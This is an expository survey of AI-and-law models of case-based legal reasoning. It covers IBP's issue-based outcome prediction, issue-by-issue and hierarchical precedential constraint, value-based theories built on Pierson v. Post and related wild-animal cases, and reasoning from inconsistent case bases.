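Tony Mason's claim against the Jack Daniel's distillery is a good test. Suppose the program has only six other cases. The plaintiffs won National Instruments, Bryce, K and G, Televation, and Boeing, and the defendant won National Rejectors.

Mason wins the secrecy issue because he took security measures and no factor counts against him. No factors bear on use, so he wins that issue by default. Improper means has no factors and no default, so the program abstains on it, but Mason can still win through the confidential relationship issue. The factors on that issue conflict because the distillery knew the recipe was confidential, but Mason had disclosed it in negotiations. National Instruments, Bryce and Boeing contain both factors, and the plaintiffs won all three cases, so Mason wins this issue too.

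The remaining issue is value. Mason had a unique product, but others could reverse engineer it. The plaintiffs won in K and G and Televation, which contain both factors. The plaintiff lost in National Rejectors, which also contains both, but had taken no security measures, a knock-out factor that is absent from Mason's case. The program can therefore explain away National Rejectors and predict that Mason wins, as he did. Without that step, it would have predicted that the defendant wins on value and therefore on the whole claim.

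The search relies on who won each past case, because the program has no record of who won each issue. A plaintiff who won must have won on value, since the claim requires it. A plaintiff who lost may have won on value and lost on something else, so the defendant's wins need closer examination. A plaintiff can establish misappropriation by showing either improper means or breach of a confidential relationship. In Boeing the defendant had used restricted materials, which supports a finding of improper means. The program therefore gives the plaintiff's win too much weight as evidence about the confidential relationship.

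A user can at least see such weak points. Ashley and Bruninghaus (2006) write in *Computer Models for Legal Prediction* that IBP shows users the counterexamples to its hypothesis and generates arguments to explain them.

### Accuracy and its limits

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 cases, 148 of which came from CATO. The program predicted the outcome of each case from the other 185. It got 170 right and 15 wrong, and abstained once. The figures below, which Bench-Capon collected, count an abstention as a failure.

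| Method | Correct predictions | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 1 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 86.5% | 0 |
| Version of CATO | 77.8% | 22 |
| IBP's logical model without the cases | 72.6% | 38 |
| Version of HYPO | 68.3% | 50 |

The strongest competitor, a program that learned rules from the cases, reached 88 percent. Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP's lead over all competitors was statistically significant. They also tested parts of IBP separately and found that the logical model and the cases both contributed to its accuracy.

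Most of IBP's lead over HYPO comes from answering more often. When HYPO gave an answer, it was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 91.9 percent for IBP. This doesn't show that HYPO is more accurate on the same cases, because the 50 on which it abstained may well have been harder. IBP's higher answer rate shows that splitting a case into issues lets a program use precedents that don't help when it compares whole cases. The comparison is also a little unfair to HYPO and CATO, since their designers never meant them to make predictions.

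Later programs have matched or beaten IBP's accuracy, but on far fewer cases, because most of the case analyses are not available to other researchers. ANGELIC, for example, got 31 of 32 cases right, and in a set that small a single mistake lowers the score by about three percentage points.

Prakken objects to using such results as evidence that a program reasons correctly about the law. They would be evidence of that only if the judges had used the same knowledge as the program in the same way. A program can predict the right winner for reasons that no court would give. For example, IBP defines knock-out factors partly by how often each side wins, but a judge does not use win rates to decide whether a plaintiff protected a secret.

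A wrong prediction is just as hard to interpret. Chorley and Bench-Capon tested a different kind of program on some of the same cases and found that most versions of it got the Mineral Deposits case wrong. The program reasoned correctly from the factors it was given, but on their reading the court had put considerable stress on a feature that none of those factors captures, possibly that the plaintiff had lent out its product in confidence.

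So IBP's accuracy is a good reason to split cases into issues when predicting their outcomes, but it does not establish whether precedents bind courts issue by issue.

### Precedents that bind one issue

Under the reason model, any new factor for the losing side is enough to distinguish a precedent, even if the factor has nothing to do with the question the precedent settled. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, therefore propose applying the model to each issue separately and combining the results with the Restatement's rules.

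They illustrate the difference with Mason and the five plaintiff wins from the previous example, in an order chosen for the purpose. The table shows each case's conflicting factors and whether the cases above it force a win for the plaintiff.

| Case | Conflicting factors | Whole cases | Issue by issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Instruments | Confidential relationship: defendant knew information was confidential / disclosures in negotiations | undecided | undecided |
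| Bryce | Confidential relationship: as in National Instruments | forced | forced |
| K and G | Value: unique product / reverse engineerable. Improper means: restricted materials used / information reverse engineered | undecided | undecided |
| Televation | Value: as in K and G. Secrecy: disclosures restricted / secrets disclosed to outsiders | undecided | only value forced |
| Mason | Value: as in K and G. Confidential relationship: as in National Instruments | undecided | forced |
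| Boeing | Secrecy: as in Televation. Confidential relationship: as in National Instruments | undecided | forced |

Earlier courts had already weighed everything in Mason. But if one compares whole cases, Mason's disclosures in negotiations distinguish K and G, and National Instruments is distinguished because his product could be reverse engineered. Each precedent lacks a weakness in Mason's claim that the other precedent addresses. If one compares the cases issue by issue, K and G settles the issue of value and National Instruments settles the issue of the confidential relationship.

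Deciding issue by issue can greatly reduce the number of factor combinations that precedents have to cover. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign 23 of CATO's 26 factors to five issues, with five to seven factors for each issue. Those 23 factors allow 2²³ combinations, or more than eight million. Taken separately, the five issues have only 64 + 32 + 128 + 64 + 32 = 320. A few dozen well-chosen precedents could settle a large share of those 320 combinations, but only a tiny fraction of the eight million if courts had to match whole cases.

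The proposal also fits how courts write. The court in Mason cited three precedents to show that a recipe can be a trade secret even if it isn't absolutely secret or is easy to copy. It did not discuss whether those cases resembled Mason's in other ways. American law schools similarly teach students to identify an issue, state the rule for it, apply the rule and draw a conclusion.

However, the precedents do not settle every issue. Mason's case has no factors about whether the distillery used the recipe, and he wins that issue because of a presumption in his favor. Like the burden of proof in the dialogue game, the presumption has to come from outside the case base. Someone also has to record how the court decided each issue. If a court simply finds for the defendant, a later court may not be able to tell which issue the plaintiff lost.

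Assigning factors to issues can be hard, as it is in Mason. The court seems to have held that Mason's security measures outweighed the ease of copying his drink. But in the scheme above, security measures belong to secrecy and ease of copying belongs to value, so no ranking of factors within a single issue can express that preference. Bench-Capon and Atkinson notice the problem and suggest either adding security measures to the factors for value or merging value and secrecy into one issue.

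Courts may make other tradeoffs of this kind, such as accepting weak evidence of a confidential relationship if the plaintiff had guarded the secret with great care. *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair 2016) describes VJAP, a prediction program with separate forms of argument for tradeoffs within an issue and between issues. If courts do trade off one issue against another, a model that treats issues separately will sometimes force an outcome that the earlier courts never committed themselves to.

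In other areas of law, the list of issues may itself come from a precedent. In Lemon v. Kurtzman (1971), the US Supreme Court reviewed two state programs that gave public money to religious schools. It set out a three-part test and found that both programs failed it. Rigoni calls such decisions framework precedents, because later courts use them more for the test than for how the facts were weighed. A case base that records only factors, a rule and an outcome cannot represent such a test.

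Bench-Capon and Atkinson point out that issues can also be broader or narrower, and that precedents constrain more decisions when the issues are narrower. One can take this further by treating a court's decision on each intermediate concept in a factor hierarchy as one that later courts must respect.

### Ice cream on Monday

Two groups published models of this kind in 2023. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty extended the reason model so that a court gives a rule for the outcome and for each intermediate concept it has to decide. Each rule ranks reasons for or against that concept, and later courts must keep all the rankings consistent. Wijnand van Woerkom and colleagues extended the result model, which needs no rules.

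Canavotto and Horty returned to Jack and Jo's household for their example, and Bench-Capon adapted it. The parents now have to decide who gets ice cream, using this hierarchy:

- Ice cream
  - Behaved at home (supports)
    - Tidied room (supports)
      - Folded clothes (supports)
      - Made bed (supports)
    - Threw toys (counts against)
  - Behaved at school (supports)
    - Handed in homework (supports)
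    - Inattentive in class (counts against)
    - Interrupted the teacher (counts against)

On Monday, Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo gave him ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. Does Jo's decision force Jack to give Emma ice cream too?

Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, define van Woerkom's model recursively, meaning that the definition refers back to itself. Let p be anything in the hierarchy. The case base forces p in a new fact situation F if F already records p. It also forces p if p is an intermediate concept or the outcome, and p held in some precedent G that meets two conditions:

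- Everything that directly supported p in G is recorded or forced in F.
- Everything directly against p that is recorded or forced in F also held in G.

These are the two conditions of the result model, applied at every level. If the hierarchy has no intermediate concepts, the definition reduces to the ordinary result model.

Suppose that the record of Max's case includes Jo's conclusions that he tidied his room and behaved at home, but not that he behaved at school. Emma's record contains only the bed and the interruption. To see whether ice cream is forced for Emma, one works down the hierarchy:

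1. Max got ice cream on the strength of behaving at home, so Emma must have behaved at home.
2. Max behaved at home because he tidied his room, so Emma must have tidied hers.
3. Max tidied his room by folding his clothes, so Emma must have folded hers.

She did not, so Jack is free to refuse.

If Jack concedes that Emma tidied her room by making her bed, step 2 is satisfied regardless of the clothes, and he has to give her ice cream. The factors are the same as before, but the answer changes because he has accepted a description that covers both children.

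Using such descriptions can be a reasonable way to follow a precedent. Suppose Max had only folded his clothes, Emma had only made her bed, and neither had behaved well or badly at school. The ordinary result model lets Jack refuse Emma because she folded no clothes. Prakken and van Woerkom say that a parent who gave her ice cream because she too had tidied her room would not seem irrational.

### Tidy, and how tidy?

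Bench-Capon thinks these models constrain too much. Jo's decision about Max may mean that behaving at home matters more than behaving at school, or only that folding clothes matters more than being inattentive. Jo's words might help to choose between these readings, but she could easily say something that fits both. For example, she might tell Max that he had behaved at home by folding his clothes, and could have ice cream although he had misbehaved at school by being inattentive.

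On the broad reading, Emma has a strong claim. She behaved at home and misbehaved at school, just like Max. But Jack may think that interrupting a teacher is worse than making a bed is good. That view is consistent with Jo's view that folding clothes outweighs inattention. Bench-Capon objects that different facts can establish the same intermediate concept with different strengths. One child may have behaved much worse at school than another, and a hierarchy of yes-or-no concepts cannot represent that difference.

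He also argues that in common law systems the intermediate concepts are not part of the law, so they should not affect what precedents force. Canavotto and Horty reply that without these concepts, courts could no longer describe their decisions in abstract terms or justify those decisions by ranking one abstract consideration above another. This is a real drawback, but as Prakken and van Woerkom note, the reply does not answer the point about strengths.

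Prakken and van Woerkom concede part of that point. In van Woerkom's model with yes-or-no factors, how badly Emma behaved at school doesn't affect her comparison with Max, because Max got ice cream without having behaved at school. It does matter if we change the cases so that both children also handed in their homework and Jo concluded that Max had behaved at school after all. Emma then has to have behaved at school too, and her interruption is a new point against that, so Jack can refuse. But this works only because of how someone chose to describe Max's case, and Prakken and van Woerkom call their own analysis "a bit ad-hoc".

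Their main reply uses a version of the model with dimensions, which van Woerkom and colleagues also published in 2023. Intermediate concepts now have values instead of being present or absent. A precedent can force a minimum value for a concept in the new case if the new case is at least as strong on everything directly below that concept. For the ice cream example, Prakken and van Woerkom assume the following values, where higher numbers are better:

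| | Max | Emma | Emma, if only inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied room | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaved at home | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaved at school | 3 | not set | not set |
| Inattentive in class | yes | no | yes |
| Interrupted the teacher | no | yes | no |
| Ice cream | yes | undecided | forced |

Assuming that making a bed makes a room tidier than folding clothes does, Emma, who made her bed, does at least as well as Max at home. Max's case would force Jack to give her ice cream only if it also implied that her behavior at school was worth at least 3. It does not, because she interrupted her teacher and Max did not, so Jack may refuse. If Emma had been inattentive instead of interrupting, she would match Max at school and do better than him at home, and Jack would have to give her ice cream.

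This gives the results that Bench-Capon wanted without abandoning intermediate concepts. But the numbers matter less than the example suggests. The result follows from the fact that Emma interrupted and Max did not, whether or not interrupting is worse than inattention. If Max had interrupted the teacher and Emma had merely been inattentive, everyone would agree that her behavior was better than his, but she would still have a fault that he lacked, and the model would leave her case undecided. The comparison of faults affects the outcome only if someone enters a value for her behavior at school.

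Emma's 3 for tidiness and her 3 for behavior at home are entries of this kind. If Jack left both blank, the comparison would move down to the clothes, and he would not have to give Emma ice cream even if she had only been inattentive. Once a precedent records such a value, though, the parents are bound by it. If they decide Emma's case and leave the 3 for tidiness in the record, the next child who makes a bed and does no worse on the clothes will get at least a 3 for tidiness. Judgments of strength can therefore build up from case to case, as rankings do in the reason model.

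Prakken and van Woerkom add that the objection about strengths also applies to Bench-Capon's preferred models, which use only basic factors, because these factors also come in degrees. For example, a child can throw one toy or twenty, and a competitor can bribe an employee in more or less questionable ways. Bench-Capon answers by turning degrees into factors before applying precedents, but this requires cut-off points, which are hard to find in the tax dispute. The dimension-based hierarchy doesn't need cut-off points, but it belongs to the result model, so it ignores the reasons that courts give. As of December 2025, nobody had formulated a version of Canavotto and Horty's model with dimensions, which would have to combine stated reasons, intermediate concepts and degrees.

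## Pierson v. Post: the values behind the factors

The models above leave many fact situations undecided, but courts still have to decide them. Some researchers accept this limit and hold that precedents support only a fortiori reasoning. Most want to go further, as Bench-Capon notes in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*. Since 1993, many have looked for the missing priorities in the purposes of the law. They test their models on the same few disputes, mostly about wild animals.

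### A fox, some ducks and a baseball

In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land in New York when Pierson killed it and carried it off. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's side claimed that hot pursuit gave him a right to the fox, and Pierson's side claimed that only physical possession would do so. The court found for Pierson. Post had made the original complaint, so researchers call him the plaintiff although his name comes second.

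Two English cases complete the original set. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, then shooting and selling them. Hickeringill maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and Keeble won. In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), Young had almost closed a large fishing net in open water when Hitchens, another commercial fisherman, went through the gap and caught the fish. The court ruled for Hitchens.

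Later work added the Massachusetts case *Ghen v. Rich* (1881). Ghen harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, and the man who found it sold it to Rich. Under whaling custom, the finder should have reported the whale and received a fee from Ghen. The court upheld the custom and ruled for Ghen.

The best-known extension concerns *Popov v. Hayashi* (2002), a dispute over the baseball that Barry Bonds hit into a San Francisco crowd in 2001 for his record 73rd home run of the season. Alex Popov got his glove on the ball, but people around him tackled him before he completed the catch. Patrick Hayashi, who had no part in the attack, picked the ball up. The judge ordered a sale and split the proceeds equally between the two men.

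The table shows these cases using the factors that Bench-Capon's *Representing Popov v Hayashi with Dimensions and Factors* takes from earlier analyses.

| Factor | Favors | Pierson | Keeble | Young | Ghen | Popov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal or ball | defendant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | plaintiff | | yes | yes | yes | |
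| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | | yes | | | |
| Defendant was earning a living | defendant | | | yes | yes | |
| Defendant was competing with plaintiff | defendant | | | yes | | yes |
| Winner | | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | plaintiff | neither |

### Where the factors run out

Suppose that Young's claim is new and that Pierson and Keeble are the only precedents. Pierson does not force a win for Hitchens, because Young was earning a living and Post was not. Keeble does not force a win for Young, because Young was not on his own land and Hitchens was earning a living too. Even if the rule in Keeble was "the plaintiff was earning a living", it would not settle the claim, because Hitchens's own livelihood is a new factor for the defendant. Young's claim is therefore undecided in both the result model and the reason model.

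A HYPO-style exchange also ends without an answer. Hitchens cites Pierson, Young distinguishes it and cites Keeble, and Hitchens distinguishes Keeble. Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* (2002) gets the same result using Prakken and Sartor's rules and priorities. A court could rank either fisherman's reasons above the other's without contradicting the earlier decisions.

Don Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, used these cases in 1993 to argue that a model also has to represent the purposes behind the factors. Judges often state these purposes. The majority in *Pierson v. Post* required more than pursuit "for the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society", fearing that hunters would otherwise keep suing each other over animals they had only seen or chased. In *Keeble*, the court wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets,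 even at some loss of certainty. In *Young*, the same fish would reach the market whoever caught them, so protecting Young would have brought no economic gain, and certainty prevailed again.

Purposes also help to sort the differences between cases. The open water makes Keeble a weaker precedent for Young, but it gives a court little reason to favor Hitchens. Even a fortiori reasoning depends on purposes, as a story that Bench-Capon retells shows. A railway station in Poland barred people with dogs from a stairway, and the station master turned away a peasant with a bear on a leash. A bear is bigger and fiercer than a dog. If the rule is there for the comfort of other passengers, these differences are further reasons to refuse the bear.

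However, the explanation of Young is partly a reconstruction. As Bench-Capon summarizes the decision, the court held that Young had never possessed the fish and that it was not for the court to say what counts as unfair competition. Those holdings are quite different from a finding that the economic benefits cancelled out.

The table also makes Pierson look simpler than it was. One judge dissented because he thought killing foxes was useful enough to deserve protection, but the table contains no factor for Post, so the listed factors provide no basis for the dissent.

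### From a decision to a ranking of values

Bench-Capon and Sartor turned Berman and Hafner's idea into a formal model in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), which treats a legal argument as a theory that must explain past decisions and decide the new case in the arguer's favor. Sartor's *Teleological arguments and theory-based dialectics* (2002) had similarly described lawsuits as contests between theories that explain the same precedents and appeal to the same values.

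In the 2003 model, each factor favors a side because deciding for that side promotes some value. Bench-Capon and Sartor leave out competition and assign values to the other four factors:

- The plaintiff had not caught the animal: less litigation, because a clear rule discourages lawsuits.
- The plaintiff was earning a living: productivity.
- The defendant was earning a living: productivity.
- The plaintiff was on his own land: property rights.

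A theory contains the cases and factors that its author considers relevant, rules built from those factors, priorities between the rules, and preferences between sets of values. The factors in a rule R promote a set of values, val(R). The central assumption is that R has priority over R′ exactly when val(R) ranks above val(R′). A theory explains a case if one of its rules supports the outcome and has priority over every rule in the theory that applies to the case and favors the other side.

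Young can now build a theory from Keeble:

1. Two rules apply to Keeble: "earning a living ⇒ plaintiff" and "not caught ⇒ defendant". Keeble won, so the first rule has priority.
2. The first rule promotes productivity and the second promotes less litigation. The decision therefore ranks productivity above less litigation.
3. The same two rules apply to Young's case, so Young should win.

Young's theory also explains Pierson, where only the second rule applies. But it omits two factors, and Hitchens can use either to reply.

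Hitchens can point out that Keeble was on his own land, so Keeble may have won because productivity and property rights together outrank less litigation. This explanation does not help Young, who was in open water, but to win, Hitchens must add a preference for less litigation over productivity alone. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such a preference arbitrary because it explains no precedent.

Hitchens can instead point out that he too was earning a living. He combines this with the fact that Young had not caught the fish to form a rule that promotes both productivity and less litigation, while Young's rule promotes only productivity. No precedent supports preferring the two values to productivity alone either, but this preference is much easier to accept, because deciding for Hitchens promotes productivity just as deciding for Young would, and also reduces litigation. Bench-Capon and Sartor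 think this is the theory Berman and Hafner attributed to the judges.

| Theory | Explanation of Keeble | Arbitrary preference | Winner of Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson alone | none | none | Hitchens |
| Add plaintiff's livelihood | productivity > less litigation | none | Young |
| Also add plaintiff's land | productivity and property > less litigation | less litigation > productivity | Hitchens |
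| Add both livelihoods | productivity > less litigation | productivity and less litigation > productivity | Hitchens |

Values can also extend a ranking to factors that no court has compared. Bench-Capon gives a trade secret example in which a plaintiff won because the defendant had bribed an employee, although the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. If the bribe matters because courts want to punish improper behavior, and the disclosure because they want companies to guard their secrets, the decision ranks the first value above the second. A later plaintiff who disclosed the secret but was deceived by the defendant should then win too. The reason model would leave this case undecided, because the earlier decision ranked bribery, not deception, above disclosure.

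The same step can create contradictions. In the example above for Horty's models, one court ranked deception above two of the plaintiff's weaknesses, and another ranked the same two weaknesses above bribery. These priorities are consistent. But if deception and bribery both promote the value of punishing improper behavior, the first decision ranks that value above whatever the two weaknesses promote, and the second ranks it below. One way to avoid the contradiction is to add the first plaintiff's security measures to the rule, since they promote a different value. The contradiction arises because a value, like a yes-or-no concept in a factor hierarchy, does not record how strongly each factor promotes it.

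### What other formalisms add by hand

Prakken's *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) stays closer to the dialogue game and adds arguments that a decision advances certain values. Prakken uses the same four factors but also counts their absence, so every case has four features. Pierson v. Post, for example, has the feature "plaintiff not earning a living". Bench-Capon thinks this looks more like a missing factor than a new one. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe an earlier version of the approach as always ranking a set of values above any smaller set it contains. Hitchens's preference follows from this general principle. They decline to make the principle a fixed part of their own model, because promoting two incompatible values may be worse than promoting one.

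*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) encodes Pierson in higher-order logic so that software can check the inferences. The encoding needs terms for pursuing and capturing an animal, and an assumption that Post's pursuit implies an intention to possess the fox. This intention supports a ruling for Post under a value labeled "WILL". The argument for Pierson relies on the value of stability and ranks it above WILL. Software can confirm that a ruling follows from these premises, but not that a court would accept them.

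Bench-Capon has also analyzed the Popov case with argument schemes like those in the ASPIC+ version of CATO. In this analysis, each of five values has one factor for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. Popov cites Keeble to argue that illegal interference outweighs an incomplete catch. But the plaintiff in Keeble also had a claim to the ducks through his land, a malicious opponent and a valuable trade, and Popov had none of these. To win, Popov needs public order to outrank the three values behind those advantages combined. His use of Keeble also depends on Bench-Capon's decision to count both Hickeringill's gunfire and the crowd's assault as "illegal interference".

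Someone also has to decide where each factor begins. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe a dimension for the hunter's control over the animal, which runs from no contact through seeing, starting, wounding and mortally wounding it to capture. Post chased the fox without catching it, so the factor "not caught" helps Pierson, while "gave chase" would help Post. "Not caught" also applies equally to Young, whose net was almost closed, and to a fisherman who has only begun to spread one. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note in *Dimensions and Values for Legal CBR* that values can both explain preferences between factors and indicate the purposes of the law. A purpose such as certainty could help justify a cut-off at capture, but certainty would then influence both which factors are listed and how they are ranked.

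### Choosing between theories

Bench-Capon and Sartor offer several criteria for comparing theories, without combining them into a single measure:

- A theory should explain as many precedents as possible, with more weight on important ones.
- Its preferences should not contradict each other, either directly or by implication.
- It should use few factors.
- It should not leave out factors that an opponent could use to attack it.
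- It should contain as few arbitrary preferences as possible.

The third and fourth criteria conflict. Bench-Capon and Sartor say the choice between them depends on whether the omitted factors played a part in past decisions, which one can find out only by reading the judgments.

The criteria can also favor a theory that makes productivity irrelevant. One such theory has only two factors, that the animal was not caught and that the plaintiff was on his own land, and uses the decision in Keeble to rank the second above the first. Keeble wins because he was on his own land, and Post and Young lose because they were not. This theory explains all three decisions with fewer factors than Hitchens's better theory and no arbitrary preferences. Its weakness is that it ignores both livelihoods. To reject it, one has to show from the judgment that Keeble's trade mattered and his land did not.

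Berman and Hafner read Keeble that way, and so does Bench-Capon in *The Missing Link Revisited*. But in the later paper on Popov, Bench-Capon reads the decision as giving Keeble a claim to the ducks because he owned the land. On that reading, the case no longer supports the preference for productivity over reducing litigation.

*The Missing Link Revisited* contains two theories that decide every possible combination of factors. In the first, a plaintiff wins if he has caught the animal, or if he was earning a living and the defendant was not. In the second, he also wins whenever he was on his own land. Both give the right winner in Pierson, Keeble and Young. They differ in a case Bench-Capon imagines, where a professional hunter shoots ducks on someone else's pond and sells them. The pond owner loses under the first theory and wins under the second.

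The four factors of the 2003 model allow 16 fact situations. Under the result model, the three decisions settle five of these and leave 11 undecided. Each of Bench-Capon's two theories settles all 16, but they give different answers in three. Both theories are consistent with the precedents, so the answers in those three situations depend on a judgment about what owning land should mean.

### What a handful of cases can test

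Someone guessing at random would pick all three winners in Pierson, Keeble and Young one time in eight. The modelers also knew the outcomes when they chose the factors and values. Agreement with these three decisions is therefore very weak evidence for a theory.

Ghen is a somewhat better test, because the early theories did not take it into account. Without the competition factor, Ghen and Young have the same factors, yet Ghen won and Young lost. Both of Bench-Capon's complete theories wrongly predict that Rich wins, and so does the theory based on land alone. Hitchens's better theory also fails, because it ranks less litigation and productivity together above productivity alone, and Ghen's victory would require the reverse. Restoring the competition factor or adding a factor for whaling custom would repair the theories. Both repairs fit the known outcomes, and the court's reasoning supports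 adding the custom factor.

Popov v. Hayashi was harder to fit. None of the factors in the table favor Popov, so under the result model Pierson forces a win for Hayashi. Bench-Capon went back to the judgment and added factors for the assault on Popov and for Hayashi's innocence. With these added, Popov wins if public order outranks legal certainty, but Hayashi wins if fairness also outranks public order. The judge did think fairness most important, but concluded that giving the ball to either man would be unfair to the other.

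The model cannot produce this result, because whatever counts against one side counts for the other. Bench-Capon suggests treating Hayashi's innocence as a defeater, a rule that blocks a decision for Popov without supporting one for Hayashi. But Rich had not interfered with Ghen's hunt either, and he still lost. Innocence seems to work as a defeater only when someone else has interfered illegally, a condition that Bench-Capon adds to fit this one case. The judge also found the wild animal cases inconclusive and relied on other precedents for the idea of dividing the proceeds.

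Bench-Capon concedes that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect four background cases to reveal every issue. The small set is still useful for comparing formalisms, since it is easy to see what each one assumes, and a single new case can refute a theory. Testing whether a theory holds more widely requires many cases that were not used to build it. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon describe CATE, a program that helps users build such theories and turns them into code. CATE makes larger tests practical, but someone still has to decide which value each factor promotes before the program can run.

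## Case bases that contradict themselves

Under Horty's reason model, a court may make a decision only if the case base stays consistent afterwards. This assumes that the case base was consistent to begin with, which real collections of decisions often aren't. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, explain that people who judge cases or label examples disagree with each other and make mistakes, and that the record may leave out a detail that mattered. Two cases can contradict each other even if their facts differ, because a side may have won one and lost the other even though its position in the case it lost was at least as strong.

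### How far the damage spreads

In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto (2022) studies the problem using a version of the tax residence dispute with ordinary factors. The cases of Mr. A and Mrs. B have been decided, and Mr. C's is pending.

| Factor | Favors | Mr. A | Mrs. B | Mr. C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one month abroad | no change | yes | yes | yes |
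| House in home country | no change | | | yes |
| Permanent job abroad | change | yes | yes | yes |
| Bank account abroad | change | | yes | |
| Outcome | | no change | change | |
| Rule | | short stay | job | |

The first decision gives the priority {job} < {short stay}, and the second gives {short stay} < {job}. A new decision adds priorities and removes none, so it cannot make the case base consistent, and the reason model therefore permits no decision. Since an outcome is forced when the court may not decide for the other side, both outcomes are forced in every fact situation, including those that don't involve short stays or jobs.

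In the result model, these two precedents don't conflict, because Mrs. B had a bank account and Mr. A did not. The conflict comes from the second court's statement that the job was enough. van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, proves that one can find all such conflicts by deleting from each precedent the winner's factors that its rule does not mention, and comparing the cases as in the result model. Deleting Mrs. B's bank account leaves her with the same facts as Mr. A and the opposite outcome. If her court had relied on the job and the bank account together, the precedents would not conflict.

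When precedents do conflict in the result model, most fact situations are unaffected. The 2024 article *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues has an example with six people whom someone has judged to be at low or high risk of committing another crime. Each pair of numbers gives a person's age and number of prior offenses:

- Low risk: (30, 1), (35, 5), (45, 4)
- High risk: (30, 2), (35, 7), (40, 3)

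Youth and prior offenses both count toward high risk. The case (40, 3) therefore forces a high-risk judgment for anyone aged 40 or younger with at least three offenses. That includes the 35-year-old with five, whom the case base records as low risk. These two cases force opposite outcomes for everyone aged 35 to 40 with three to five offenses, a total of 18 combinations of age and offenses. Everywhere else, the six cases force at most one outcome. A 20-year-old with ten offenses is still high risk, a 50-year-old with none is low risk, and a 45-year-old with seven is undecided.

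### Adding no new contradictions

Horty sketched a way to repair the reason model, and Canavotto worked it out. Let inc(Γ) be the set of contradictions in a case base Γ, meaning the pairs of reasons that Γ ranks in both orders. A court may add a decision c exactly when

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

so that every contradiction in the enlarged case base was already there before. The court does not have to repair old contradictions, but it may not create new ones.

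Mr. C's only factor in favor of a change is his job, so a decision for him would have to rank {job} above {short stay, house}. Mr. A's case already gives the reverse ranking, because if a short stay outweighs a job, a short stay and a house together do too. A house was not a factor in Mrs. B's case, so this contradiction would be new, and the court cannot find a change. Finding no change because of the short stay adds only priorities that Mr. A's case has already established. The court must therefore find no change, even though the two precedents contradict each other.

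*An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) explains this result by adding the facts in stages. The short stay alone calls for no change. Once the job is added, Mrs. B's case provides an argument for a change. Adding the house defeats that argument, because Mrs. B had no house. The explanation therefore identifies the house as the deciding fact.

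Canavotto proves that on a consistent case base the new requirement permits exactly the same decisions as the old one. On any case base, at least one decision is always permitted, so a court never faces contradictory obligations. Her results also lead to a simple test, which extends Prakken's search for relevant differences. An outcome is forced exactly when both of these are true:

- Some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case.
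- Every precedent with the opposite outcome has at least one.

The two outcomes can never both be forced, because the first condition of the test for one side contradicts the second condition for the other. If both sides have a precedent without relevant differences, as they would for a taxpayer with just a short stay and a job, the court may decide either way. The result model instead counts both outcomes as forced whenever each side has a precedent that applies, as it does for the people aged 35 to 40 in the example above. Canavotto's answer is more useful to a court that has to decide, but "undecided" now covers cases where neither side has an applicable precedent as well as cases where both do.

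The court's choice of reason is also limited, as in the original model. Suppose a fourth taxpayer has all four factors in the table. The court may find a change because of the job and the bank account together, but not because of the job alone, which Mr. A's case ranks below a short stay. It may find no change because of the short stay and the house together, but not because of the short stay alone, which Mrs. B's case ranks below a job.

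Checking for new contradictions directly would mean comparing every reason for one side with every reason for the other, which is more than 67 million pairs with CATO's 26 factors. Canavotto proves that checking the precedents is enough. If p of them favor the other side and q favor the side the court wants to choose, the check takes at most p + 2q comparisons, or fewer than 300 for a case base of 150.

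### Counting precedents

When conflicting precedents leave the court free to decide either way, Canavotto suggests counting them. One decision is better than another if fewer precedents conflict with it and at least as many support it. In her example, two precedents favor the plaintiff and one favors the defendant, so the plaintiff should win. She leaves open what to do when each side has some possible decisions that are better than some of the other side's.

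Counting precedents gives each one the same weight, which can produce the wrong result. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) describes a case about whether police had grounds to suspect a driver of carrying drugs. The driver was nervous, refused a search and gave suspicious answers, and a fourth, miscellaneous factor was also present. Two applicable precedents found grounds for suspicion and one found none. A majority vote would therefore find grounds, but the court found none. The two precedents in the majority largely repeat each other, because one contains all the factors of the other. Morello and colleagues discard the more remote of the two and weight the remaining precedents by how often they have agreed with other decisions, which gives the same result as the court.

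A more cautious program answers only when all the applicable precedents agree, which is Canavotto's test applied to the result model. It answered in about 69 percent of the drug-stop decisions, compared with 83 percent for a majority vote.

### Measuring the conflict

There are several ways to measure how inconsistent a case base is, and they can give very different impressions. The most common is the consistency percentage, the share of cases whose outcome no other case contradicts. In the example with six people, two cases contradict each other and the other four have no conflicts, so the case base is 67 percent consistent.

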